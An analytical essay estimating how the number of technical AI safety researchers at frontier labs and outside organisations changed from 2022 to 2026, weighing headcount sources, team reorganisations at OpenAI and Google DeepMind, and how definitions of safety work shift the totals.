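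The two other outside organisations on McAleese's 2022 list that had stopped technical research by 2025 are poor examples of a move into the labs, because the labs didn't cause either to stop. The Future of Humanity Institute closed after years of administrative trouble with its faculty at Oxford, and MIRI turned to advocacy because its leaders changed their minds about what would help. Some of their researchers may have gone to labs afterwards.

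Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic got far more attention than Bowman's, but it was between two labs. Such moves can make one lab's safety team seem to be collapsing and another's seem to be booming.

Researchers have also left the labs for outside organisations, and a few of them had a disproportionate effect. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Tom McGrath, who had worked on interpretability at DeepMind, co-founded Goodfire. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. On McAleese's 2025 list, these three organisations have 110 technical FTEs between them, about three times the 35 that the labs added after 2022. Former lab staff weren't solely responsible for those jobs, especially at the government institute, but a senior researcher who leaves a lab can make room for dozens of people outside it.

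The disputes of autumn 2026 have so far produced more protest than departures, at least in public. Curi reported that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues endorsed his concerns but stayed in their jobs. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition about the pace of AI development. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. One resignation is very small relative to the labs' safety teams, though some of the petition's signers could still leave.

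Curi's reporting also suggests one reason unhappy researchers stay. Employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, though the company said its positions depended mainly on what it saw in its own technology. If the employees are right, a researcher who leaves gives up some influence over the company as well as a salary. That influence, which universities and nonprofits can't offer, would make labs attractive even to people who distrust them.

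### How labs can grow without taking people from outside

A lab can double its safety team without hiring anyone from a university or a nonprofit. Some of the new members may already have worked at the lab. Teichman found that labs fill implementation roles largely from their own engineering staff, who know the company's systems and standards. When an engineer at Google DeepMind moves from a product team to a safety team, the lab's safety headcount rises by one without any outside organization losing a researcher.

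Other recruits are new to the field, which many people want to join. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025. Labs could find many junior researchers in a pool of that size, but they would have more trouble finding senior ones. Kidd said that hiring managers across the field had money and vacancies but struggled to find good enough candidates, and the surest place to find an experienced safety researcher is at another safety organisation. Hiring newcomers is therefore a more convincing explanation for growth in the lower ranks of a lab team than among its leaders.

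If the labs were taking researchers faster than outside organisations could replace them, at least some of the larger outside organisations should have had trouble growing. At the start of 2026, Kidd's impression was that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, which is much faster than the field as a whole. But he also thought that FAR.AI was doubling every year, on far lower salaries. MATS alumni have also started new organisations, including Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval, and one alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. This is consistent with a growing number of newcomers joining both the labs and outside organisations, while a small number of senior people moved in each direction.

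These data don't test a weaker version of the view, which is that the labs may have drawn in people who would otherwise have become professors or nonprofit researchers, without taking anyone who already held such a post. A graduate who goes straight to Anthropic isn't counted as a loss to a university, but ten years later the university might have one fewer senior researcher as a result. Kidd's salary figures make this plausible. To show that it happened, we would need to know what the labs' recruits would have done without those offers, and we can't learn that from the MATS surveys or Clay's profiles.

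Fellowships also make it hard to say who is inside a lab. MATS doesn't employ its fellows, who live on grants from a third party. Of the 36 who stayed on in spring 2024, 45% worked at a shared office in London, 11% worked at FAR Labs in Berkeley, and the rest worked remotely. By employment, funding and location, they are outside the labs. Yet many of their mentors work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind and help choose the research questions, and alumni rated lab researchers among their most valuable mentors. This weakens the complaint about lost mentors, since a senior researcher who joins a lab can still teach people outside it. Mentoring also gives the labs time to assess possible recruits.

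McAleese counted MATS as an outside organisation with 20 FTEs. Moving all 20 to the labs would raise the lab share in 2025 from 15% to 18%, but many MATS mentors don't work at labs, so the justified increase would be smaller. Anthropic's own fellows are also hard to classify, because they spend a few months on research with its staff and may then take a job at a nonprofit. Headcounts taken in spring and autumn could therefore show someone leaving a lab who had never held a permanent post there.

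## The view that technical safety work shrank

Nobody has published a count showing that technical safety research shrank across the whole field after 2022. Every count that covers more than one year shows growth. McAleese's total for 2025 is 604, while his total for 2022 reaches only 420 even when every group he had missed is added. The 580 technical FTEs that Hilton took from Leech's model for 2022 are not directly comparable with McAleese's 604, because they include academics in neighbouring fields, most of whom McAleese left out. Comparing the two figures anyway would show almost no growth.

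People who say technical safety work shrank are usually making a narrower claim, which could be true even while the number of technical researchers rises. Many are thinking of particular employers, above all OpenAI, which since 2024 has broken up several teams whose work included safety. Others mean that technical research is now a smaller part of AI safety because policy work grew faster, or that the effort to make AI safe has fallen behind the effort to make it more capable.

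### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people, but it lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI said it was integrating the group into its other research instead of keeping a separate team, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024), citing Wired, reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, was to lead research on the risks of more powerful models. Schulman had also left by late August.

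The usual figure for OpenAI's losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that about 16 were left. Goldman described this loss of about 47% as "nearly half". Other writers gave larger figures. Fortune (2024) reported "around half" in October, and *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, an article about a later departure, gives "more than half".

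Kokotajlo's numbers are one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left. OpenAI gave Goldman a statement about its safety record but no headcount. The 30 may include some governance staff, since Kokotajlo was counting everyone who worked on issues related to AGI safety. Still, his account fits reasonably well with McAleese's lists, which have 20 technical safety FTEs at OpenAI in 2022 and 15 in 2025, because OpenAI could have hired for Superalignment in 2023 and lost those people in 2024.

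Goldman names ten people who left, including Sutskever and Leike. Leike and Schulman stayed in the field by moving to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company. Goldman doesn't say where the other seven went. Kokotajlo also said that some former Superalignment members had joined other teams at OpenAI, where they could work on similar projects.

The best argument that OpenAI's safety effort fell is that the people who stayed could do less. Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power, even though OpenAI had promised it a large share. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was considered fit to publish. If both were right, the remaining 16 people may have produced less than half of what 30 would have, and headcounts would not show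 that loss in output.

OpenAI also employs people who work on the safety of its current models, and Kokotajlo's figures exclude them. The two groups are hard to separate. Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers developed some of the most effective ways of stopping today's models from writing malware or giving instructions for bioweapons. A researcher who moved from Superalignment to a team improving those methods would count as a loss in Kokotajlo's figures but might still count as a technical safety researcher in McAleese's.

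Later reorganisations are weaker evidence. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work to other teams. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven employees had transferred to other teams. The team doesn't seem to have done technical alignment research. OpenAI described it as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission", according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, and said its members would do similar work in their new roles. Closing it took few, if any, people out of technical research.

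The end of a team may be weak evidence about staff numbers, as the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows. The team assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget corrected its own story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

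The two accounts differ less than they seem. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody appears to have lost a job, and that OpenAI doesn't dispute that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. According to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI had also described the work as distributed across several teams more than a year earlier, when Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a previous head of preparedness, left the role.

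A headcount would be the same whether or not the Preparedness team still exists, but the change could still matter. People who each assess one risk may miss how several combine, and a head of preparedness may be better placed to object to a release than a specialist inside another team. OpenAI's previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, also left in 2026. So the company may have lost experience and authority on safety even if it kept the same number of researchers.

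### The Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI's technical work had both begun to shrink by about 2020. McAleese gives 2024 as the closing year for both, which makes their decline look more recent than it was.

Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts FHI's peak at around 40 staff, just before the pandemic. Only some did technical AI safety research, while others worked on biosecurity, ethics, the long-term future of civilisation and AI governance. The governance team, the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

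Starting in 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at FHI, which left a large part of a £13.3 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy unspent. Lead researchers and many junior ones left during the freeze. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Much of FHI's decline must therefore have happened before 2022, so treating the closure as the loss of a full-sized institute exaggerates the fall since then.

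According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), its alumni will continue their research at Oxford and elsewhere, and labs, government agencies, nonprofits and university centres now study its topics. The statement doesn't give the number of people who went to each type of organisation, but some individuals can be traced. For example, Owain Evans, whose 2021 paper on AI systems that don't lie is among FHI's listed publications, now leads Truthful AI, a research group with 3 FTEs on McAleese's 2025 list.

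MIRI chose to leave technical research because its leaders had concluded that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, was going far too slowly to prevent disaster. MIRI (2025) describes technical research as the institute's main focus from 2000 to about 2022, but MIRI (2024) dates the first cutbacks to late 2020 and 2021. In 2023, its leaders turned to persuading governments and the public that the development of smarter-than-human AI should stop.

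The largest visible loss came at the end of June 2024, when the agent foundations team left MIRI. Agent foundations research studies, largely with mathematics, how an intelligent system reasons and pursues goals. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but wrote in its newsletter that parting ways made the most sense. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not found funding. He continued his research and asked readers to support it through Patreon.

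The team has since partly re-formed. Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* reports that Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, all formerly at MIRI, have joined him and Kaarel Hänni at an organisation called Resolution, where they plan to continue the same kind of research and recruit more people. Resolution isn't on McAleese's 2025 list. A count made in the summer of 2024 might have missed Demski, while a count made after the new team formed would show a new organisation with five researchers, at least three of whom had been in the field for years.

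MIRI (2025) says it still supports a small amount of alignment research in-house. The organisation itself did not shrink much. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, projected $5.6 million for 2024, and expected $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025. MIRI is therefore a clear case of policy and communications replacing technical research.

Even added together, these losses are small compared with the growth elsewhere. They would total 49 if everyone concerned had given up safety work for good: the 14 people who left OpenAI, the 28 FTEs that FHI, MIRI and Sam Bowman's group at New York University had in 2022, and all seven members of Mission Alignment. The outside organisations founded from 2023 onwards have 233 technical FTEs on McAleese's list. The loss may have been much more serious for agent foundations, a small specialty whose share of safety papers has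 also fallen, because a new interpretability start-up doesn't replace agent foundations work.

### Smaller relative to policy work

McAleese's totals are the best evidence that technical research became a smaller share of AI safety. In 2022 he counted 277 technical FTEs out of 363 in all, or 76%. In 2025 he counted 604 out of 1,104, or 55%. (The first version of the 2025 lists gives 620 out of 1,109, or 56%.) Technical FTEs more than doubled, but non-technical FTEs rose almost sixfold, from 86 to 500.

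Google Scholar tags also suggest that policy work grew quickly. McAleese found 45 researchers with the "AI governance" tag in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. People choose their own tags, so some of the increase may come from established researchers adopting a fashionable label.

A reader who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought McAleese had overcounted some policy institutes. McAleese had counted 25 FTEs at the centre, but it covers many topics in ethics and the humanities, and the reader guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work dealt with the risks of very advanced AI. The reader expected similar overcounts for other broad organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese agreed that he might have been too generous.

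This objection can't explain the whole fall in the technical share. The non-technical total for 2025 would have to be about 188 instead of 500 to bring the share back to 76%. The European AI Office, which didn't exist in 2022, accounts for 50 of the 500.

A bigger problem is that McAleese probably missed much of the policy field in 2022. The first version of his 2025 list has 294 non-technical FTEs at organisations that, by his founding dates, already existed in 2022. That is more than three times the 86 he counted in 2022. Some of those organisations have certainly grown, but growth is unlikely to explain all of the difference. The table shows the technical share under different assumptions.

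| Treatment | Technical share, 2022 | Technical share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's separate lists for each year | 76% | 55% |
| Every non-technical row halved in 2025 only | 76% | 71% |
| 2025 lists only, backcast to 2022 | 57% | 55% |

In the last row, both parts of the field are estimated in the same way, assuming that every organisation was as large in 2022 as in 2025, and the technical share hardly changes. The technical share therefore fell by between about 2 and 21 percentage points, depending mainly on how many people already worked on policy in 2022.

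A fall of 21 points would still not mean that anyone had stopped doing technical research. Policy work would have reduced technical work only if it took people or money that would otherwise have gone there. This happened at MIRI, and a reader of its strategy announcement, MIRI (2024), feared that it would happen more widely, expecting MIRI to fail at politics but succeed in discouraging people from technical research. If MIRI did discourage some people, they were too few to stop McAleese's technical total from rising. Much of the new policy work is at government bodies, whose budgets would probably not otherwise have gone to technical safety research.

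### Smaller relative to capabilities research

The comparison with capabilities research is more worrying, because safety researchers are trying to keep up with it. A reader of McAleese's 2025 estimate cited figures showing that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled. The reader also cited a doubling of machine-learning papers roughly every two years, and concluded that capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's 21% for technical safety.

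Those figures imply quite different annual growth rates. Doubling every two years is 41%, tripling in four years is 32%, and OpenAI's tenfold growth is 78% if it took four years. The rate for safety research is also uncertain. McAleese's two actual counts give 30%, close to the bottom of the reader's range, so across the field safety research may have fallen only slightly behind.

The gap is much clearer at OpenAI. The company had 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 less than a year later, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. Kokotajlo's 30 AGI safety staff would have been about 4% of the smaller company, and the 16 who remained were less than 1% of the larger one. Kokotajlo's definition of safety work is narrow, and the dates don't match exactly, but no plausible correction for the dates would remove a fall that large. Other labs may differ. Kidd's impression was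 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, which, if correct, is faster than most companies can grow.

All of these comparisons use total staff, and most employees of a large AI company don't do capabilities research. OpenAI in 2021 was mainly a research organisation. By 2025 it had hundreds of millions of users and needed salespeople, lawyers, customer support staff and engineers to run its products. If a lab's safety team grew from 20 to 60 people over such a period, its share of total staff could fall even as its share of research staff rose.

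| Compared with (invented figures) | 2021 | 2025 | Safety staff per 100, 2021 | Safety staff per 100, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 300 | 3,000 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| All researchers and engineers | 150 | 900 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Researchers developing new models | 80 | 200 | 25.0 | 30.0 |

The same safety team becomes a much smaller share of the company but grows slightly relative to the number of people developing new models. Both results are valid. An engineer who makes the chatbot respond faster doesn't make the model more capable, but one who builds the system for training it on more chips probably does, and outsiders often can't tell the two apart by job title. Some employees could be counted on both sides of the ratio, because training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful.

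The reader's figures also combine lab employees with machine-learning papers, many of which come from universities. If everyone who publishes on machine learning counts as a capabilities researcher, the comparison group includes tens of thousands of people, many of whom have no influence on frontier models. A useful ratio would compare technical safety staff with the people who develop frontier models at the same companies on the same dates. The labs could calculate this ratio from their own records, but outsiders would have to guess both numbers.

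People also disagree about whether safety research needs to keep pace at all. McAleese compared the field with earlier technical projects and argued that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major problem. A reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, and that the field could be using its existing resources faster.

The answer probably depends on the kind of research. If somebody finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model's internal workings, every lab might be able to use it, however many engineers it employs. But testers have to repeat dangerous-capability evaluations for each new model and redesign them as models improve. A testing team that stays the same size while its company releases models more often will have less time for each one.

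## How many safety researchers the labs employ

Whether safety research moved into the labs depends heavily on how many safety researchers work there. McAleese's 2025 list has 90 technical FTEs at the labs and 514 elsewhere. If 90 is right, the labs' share has probably been flat or falling since 2022. If the labs had 200, their share was 28%, which is at least as high as their 2022 share under any reading of that year's lists.

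Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't publish how many safety researchers they employ. The available figures come from staff remarks, outside estimates and answers to a questionnaire, and few of them cover the same kinds of work.

### Google DeepMind

The best figures are for Google DeepMind, because they come from inside the company and include growth rates. In August 2024 its main safety group consisted of AGI Alignment, which worked on interpretability and on ways for people to supervise very capable models, and Frontier Safety, which assessed whether the company's models could cause severe harm. Rohin Shah, one of the group's leaders, told a reader who asked about the size of the two teams that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundary. Even the higher figure excluded people working on the safety of current products and on robustness to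 deliberate attacks.

Shah also said that the teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. He calculated these rates using one choice of where the teams' boundary lies and expected other choices to give similar rates. Over the two periods, the group would have grown by a factor of 1.90 (1.39 × 1.37), so a group of 30 to 50 people in August 2024 would have had about 16 to 26 at the end of 2022. This agrees well with McAleese's estimate of 20 people at DeepMind in September 2022, which was based on counting authors on its safety papers.

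His 2025 figure of 30 fits less well with Shah's estimate, since it is the bottom of the range Shah gave a year earlier and the group was still expanding. In February 2025 it was advertising for research scientists and engineers, and Shah said people were by far its biggest bottleneck. If the group grew by 19% in the year after August 2024, half its earlier pace, it would have had about 36 to 60 people when McAleese made his second list.

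### OpenAI and Anthropic

The main insider figure for OpenAI is Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of people working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to 16 in 2024. Shah's impression gives some support to the starting figure of about 30. He thought OpenAI's team had probably been about as large as DeepMind's before people began to leave, and his figures put DeepMind's team at 22 to 36 people at the start of 2024. McAleese put OpenAI's team at 15 people in September 2025, which suggests that OpenAI had not rebuilt it a year later.

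Anthropic has the most FTEs of any lab on McAleese's 2025 list, at 40, and an error in its count would matter most. In early 2025 Shah thought that Anthropic probably had a "substantially larger" safety team than DeepMind. If DeepMind had between 30 and 50 people at the time, Anthropic probably had more than 40 even before its 2025 hiring. Kidd's impression that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year also suggests a number above 40.

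A reader of McAleese's 2025 list was surprised by how small the Anthropic and Google DeepMind figures were. McAleese replied that he had based them partly on the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might have underestimated such fast-growing companies, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

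### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety about twice a year and sends them a questionnaire. In it, the institute asks for almost exactly the missing figure, the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers on each technical safety team, with each person counted once. It also asks companies to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), from longer-term research such as interpretability.

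Three of the seven companies replied to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 survey. According to the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported four full-time-equivalent staff. Three were on a team that combined long-term research with jailbreak prevention, and one worked only on product safety. The Chinese company Zhipu AI called the matter confidential, and OpenAI wrote that it had "multiple teams across safety research" but gave no number. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not return the questionnaire, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which also advised OpenAI to rebuild its lost safety team capacity.

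More companies took part in the next round, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, but only Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, gave a number, reporting 20 to 30 full-time equivalents. OpenAI listed seven subteams and projects, including mechanistic interpretability, alignment evaluations and "Automating Alignment". Anthropic named several teams. Google DeepMind and xAI returned the questionnaire but did not answer this question.

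The pattern was similar in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Z.ai answered "10+"; OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams; and Google DeepMind again left the question blank. None of the three labs with the most safety researchers gave the institute a number in any of these three rounds.

OpenAI's list is still a useful check on McAleese's figure of 15, which would mean about two people for each of the seven subteams and projects. Some of the seven may share staff, and a project can be small, but a group of 30 or 40 seems more likely. The list doesn't show whether the group grew or shrank, because nobody asked OpenAI the same question in 2022.

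### Estimates for several labs together

The highest count of people described as safety staff comes from Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, reports that she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. The summary puts OpenAI at roughly 200 and xAI at two or three. If those figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

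OpenAI is unlikely to have gone from 15 safety researchers to 200 in six months, so most of the difference must come from how "safety researcher" is defined. As Mentat points out, the column doesn't define a safety role, and alignment research is a different job from policy or trust and safety (dealing with abuse of a product).

The Shallow Review, an annual survey that sorts technical safety papers and posts into research agendas, gives an even larger number. Its 2025 edition estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model so that it gives better answers. Most of them are on the labs' post-training teams, which turn a newly trained model into a usable product. The survey's *Methodology* says that it relies on public information and leaves out most work on misuse.

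The table puts the available figures side by side.

| Lab | Date | People or FTEs | Source | Work included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Sept 2022 | 20 | McAleese | Authors of papers tagged as safety |
| Google DeepMind | Aug 2024 | 30 to 50 | Shah | AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety, without product safety or robustness |
| Google DeepMind | Sept 2025 | 30 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety teams |
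| OpenAI | Sept 2022 | 20 | McAleese | Authors of safety papers |
| OpenAI | Before the 2024 departures | about 30 | Kokotajlo | AGI safety, perhaps with some governance |
| OpenAI | Aug 2024 | about 16 | Kokotajlo | Same as above |
| OpenAI | Sept 2025 | 15 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety teams |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 200 | Mentat | Undefined |
| Anthropic | Sept 2022 | 15 (range 5 to 40) | McAleese | Researchers, engineers and analysts on existential risk |
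| Anthropic | Sept 2025 | 40 | McAleese | Full-time technical safety teams |
| Meta | Sept 2025 | 5 | McAleese | Alignment and safety group |
| xAI | July 2025 | 4 | Future of Life Institute | Long-term research and product safety |
| xAI | March 2026 | 2 or 3 | Mentat | Undefined |
| Z.ai | Dec 2025 | 20 to 30 | Future of Life Institute | Evaluation, safety and post-training teams |
| Z.ai | July 2026 | 10+ | Future of Life Institute | Product safety |
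| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI | March 2026 | about 373 | Olson, as summarised by Mentat | Undefined |
| Most labs | Late 2025 | over 500 | Shallow Review | Post-training that makes models behave better |

### Why the boundary decides the number

At least four kinds of work at a lab could count as technical safety: studying risks from future models, testing new models for dangerous capabilities, building safeguards against misuse, and training current products to behave well. The headcount depends on which of these are included. The last two probably employ the most people, because a product with hundreds of millions of users needs them every day.

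Even when a company counts its own safety staff, the total can depend heavily on which teams it includes. Z.ai reported 20 to 30 FTEs in December 2025, covering an evaluation team, a safety team and a post-training team. Seven months later it reported "10+", covering one Safety Center that worked on jailbreak prevention, classifiers and other product safety. Z.ai may simply have left the post-training team out of the second count, so the lower figure doesn't show that it lost half its safety staff. If only long-term research counts, the 2026 figure includes no safety researchers.

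Team names don't settle who counts as a safety researcher. The Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* entry lists a Mitigations team whose work ranges from banning accounts, which has little to do with research, to training models to refuse harmful requests, which may involve developing a new training method. Anthropic lists interpretability, its Frontier Red Team, societal impacts and economics as separate areas of work. Most counts of technical safety would include the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find out what they can do, but leave out the economics team, which studies the effects of AI on companies and workers.

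McAleese's list may count safety staff more narrowly inside the labs than outside them. Outside the labs, it includes 100 FTEs at three organisations that mainly test models (the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research) and 21 at AI security organisations such as Lakera and Gray Swan AI. The list therefore includes people who protect AI products from attack at Lakera, but it may leave out people who do the same job on a lab's safeguards team.

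He could make the two counts comparable by adding the labs' evaluators and safeguards staff, but nobody outside the labs knows how many there are. He could instead remove the 121 FTEs from the non-lab count, which would raise the labs' 2025 share from 15% to 19%. That share would be slightly too high, because the labs' figure of 90 surely includes some evaluators, such as those in DeepMind's Frontier Safety team.

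### Research roles and production roles

A narrower rule would count research and leave out production. This has some basis in how the labs hire, since MATS Research found in interviews that the labs treat research and implementation as separate roles.

This rule works only as long as people stay in either research or product safety, and at Google DeepMind many no longer do. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their group now focuses more on getting its work into production. Its interpretability researchers, for instance, studied probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity, and then helped build the ones Google uses to catch misuse of its Gemini models. A researcher who did both was doing research at first and product safety a year later.

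The group also has a new area, Deep Alignment, which works with the Gemini teams on how the models turn out after training. The group used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities because working on them took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It changed its approach because it now thinks today's models are probably similar to the ones that will substantially speed up AI research. A count limited to long-term research might leave out some of these people, even though they still aim to reduce severe risks.

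In 2024 Shah's group did much of the Frontier Safety work itself, but Shah and Farquhar say it is now "spread across a huge number of teams across Google". Counting only the original group would miss most of the expansion, while counting every contributor would include people who spend a few hours a month on it. Full-time equivalents are meant to account for part-time work, but an outsider can't estimate them without knowing how people divide their time.

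OpenAI's safety teams have also become harder to separate from the rest of the company. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that after OpenAI's head of safety systems left in July 2026, the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the former head of alignment, as vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would involve safety earlier in decisions about models, products and releases. The change does not affect the 2025 counts, but it will make later counts difficult to compare with them.

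### How many researchers the labs would need

Because the lab figure is so uncertain, it helps to ask how large it would have to be for the lab share to have stayed the same. If the labs had a share *s* in 2022 and there were 514 FTEs outside them in 2025, the labs would have needed

L = 514 × s / (1 − s)

On McAleese's published lists, the labs employed 55 of 277 FTEs in 2022, or 19.9%, and would have needed about 127 FTEs in 2025 to keep that share. This estimate is sensitive to the 2022 list's "other" row and to the 143 FTEs at outside organisations that McAleese found only later.

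| Treatment of the outside organisations | Lab share, 2022 | Growth outside the labs, 2022 to 2025 | Lab FTEs needed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 20% | 2.3-fold | 127 |
| Drop "other" from 2022 | 28% | 3.6-fold | 199 |
| Add the same 80 "other" FTEs to 2025 | 20% | 2.7-fold | 147 |
| Replace "other" in 2022 with the 143 missed FTEs | 16% | 1.8-fold | 99 |
| Keep "other" and add the 143 missed FTEs | 13% | 1.4-fold | 77 |

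(With McAleese's uncorrected 2025 total of 620, the first two results would be about 131 and 205.)

McAleese's figure of 90 is below the target in every row but the last. The gap in the first row is 37, less than the uncertainty about Anthropic alone. Suppose Google DeepMind had 48 people in September 2025, the middle of the 36 to 60 range, and McAleese was right about OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic would then have needed about 59 people, instead of his figure of 40, to keep the lab share at 20%, which seems quite possible. It would have needed about 131 to match a 2022 share of 28%, which would require a much larger error in his Anthropic figure.

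Any correction to the 2025 figures has to be made for 2022 as well. McAleese may have missed lab researchers then too, and his range for Anthropic went up to 40. Based on the published lists, each additional lab researcher in 2022 means that 2.3 more are needed in 2025 for the share to hold. If Anthropic had 25 people in 2022 instead of 15, it would have needed more than 80 in 2025 instead of 59.

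If the count missed the same fraction of lab researchers in both years, the error doesn't affect whether their share rose. Their share rose only if the labs grew faster than everyone else, whose numbers grew 2.3-fold on the published lists. DeepMind grew 1.9-fold between the end of 2022 and August 2024, so another 22% by September 2025 would have matched that. Anthropic grew 2.7-fold even on McAleese's figures. OpenAI had as many safety researchers as DeepMind in 2022 but then shrank, which accounts for much of the labs' slow total growth.

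These figures suggest that two of the three main labs roughly kept pace with the outside organisations or grew faster, while the third fell far behind. On a narrow count, the labs' combined share of safety researchers probably stayed within a few percentage points of its 2022 level. If McAleese's list missed many outside organisations that already existed in 2022, then outside headcount grew more slowly than it appears, and the labs' growth looks stronger by comparison.

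A broad definition of safety work would probably give a different answer. Olson's count of 373 people at the labs and McAleese's count of 514 elsewhere put the lab share at 42%, but Olson's count is loose and McAleese's is strict. Measuring the trend would also require an equally loose count of the labs in 2022. Based on the published lists, the share would have risen if fewer than about 161 people at these labs did safety work under the broad definition in 2022, or fewer than about 145 after allowing for six more months of growth outside the labs.

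The labs probably had fewer product safety staff before ChatGPT. OpenAI had only 770 employees as late as November 2023, Anthropic was still new in 2022, and xAI didn't exist yet. The labs also had far fewer users whose behaviour they needed to monitor. Safety work that protects and improves products has therefore probably shifted towards the labs by growing inside them, where the products are. Confirming this would also require counting product safety staff at other companies and academics who work on robustness.

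### The Shallow Review's growth rate

The Shallow Review says that the field is growing "at around 20% a year", close to the 21% in McAleese's 2025 analysis. There is no sign that the two rates come from different data, so their agreement adds little confidence in either. The review gives its rate without a source or calculation, in a note about whether people can go on compiling the list by hand, and doesn't say whether the rate refers to people, papers or organisations. McAleese published his 21% about two months before the review's period ended, so its compilers could have rounded his figure.

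The review's own data can't have produced the 20% figure. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, which is growth of 50% and then 167%. Its compilers say that the field was larger in 2025 but that they also searched harder, and they used software to collect more than 3,000 candidate links. Because the better search explains part of the rise, the link counts can't be used to calculate the field's growth rate.

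Kidd's estimate that the number of researchers was growing 25% a year is similar too, but he had shared data with McAleese, so the three rates should not count as independent measurements. DeepMind's growth of 39% in 2023 is well above all three, and it is better evidence about a lab because it comes from someone who could see the staff list.

### What a headcount leaves out

Two researchers with the same job title each count as one FTE, but they may be able to do very different amounts of work, partly because they have different amounts of computing power. Computing power was a source of conflict at OpenAI before the Superalignment team broke up. At DeepMind, Shah said in February 2025 that none of his group's projects was short of it. For increases of up to 25%, he expected extra people to be about ten times as valuable as the same percentage increase in computing power. If both accounts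 are right, a safety researcher at DeepMind in 2025 could probably run more of the experiments they wanted than one at OpenAI in early 2024.

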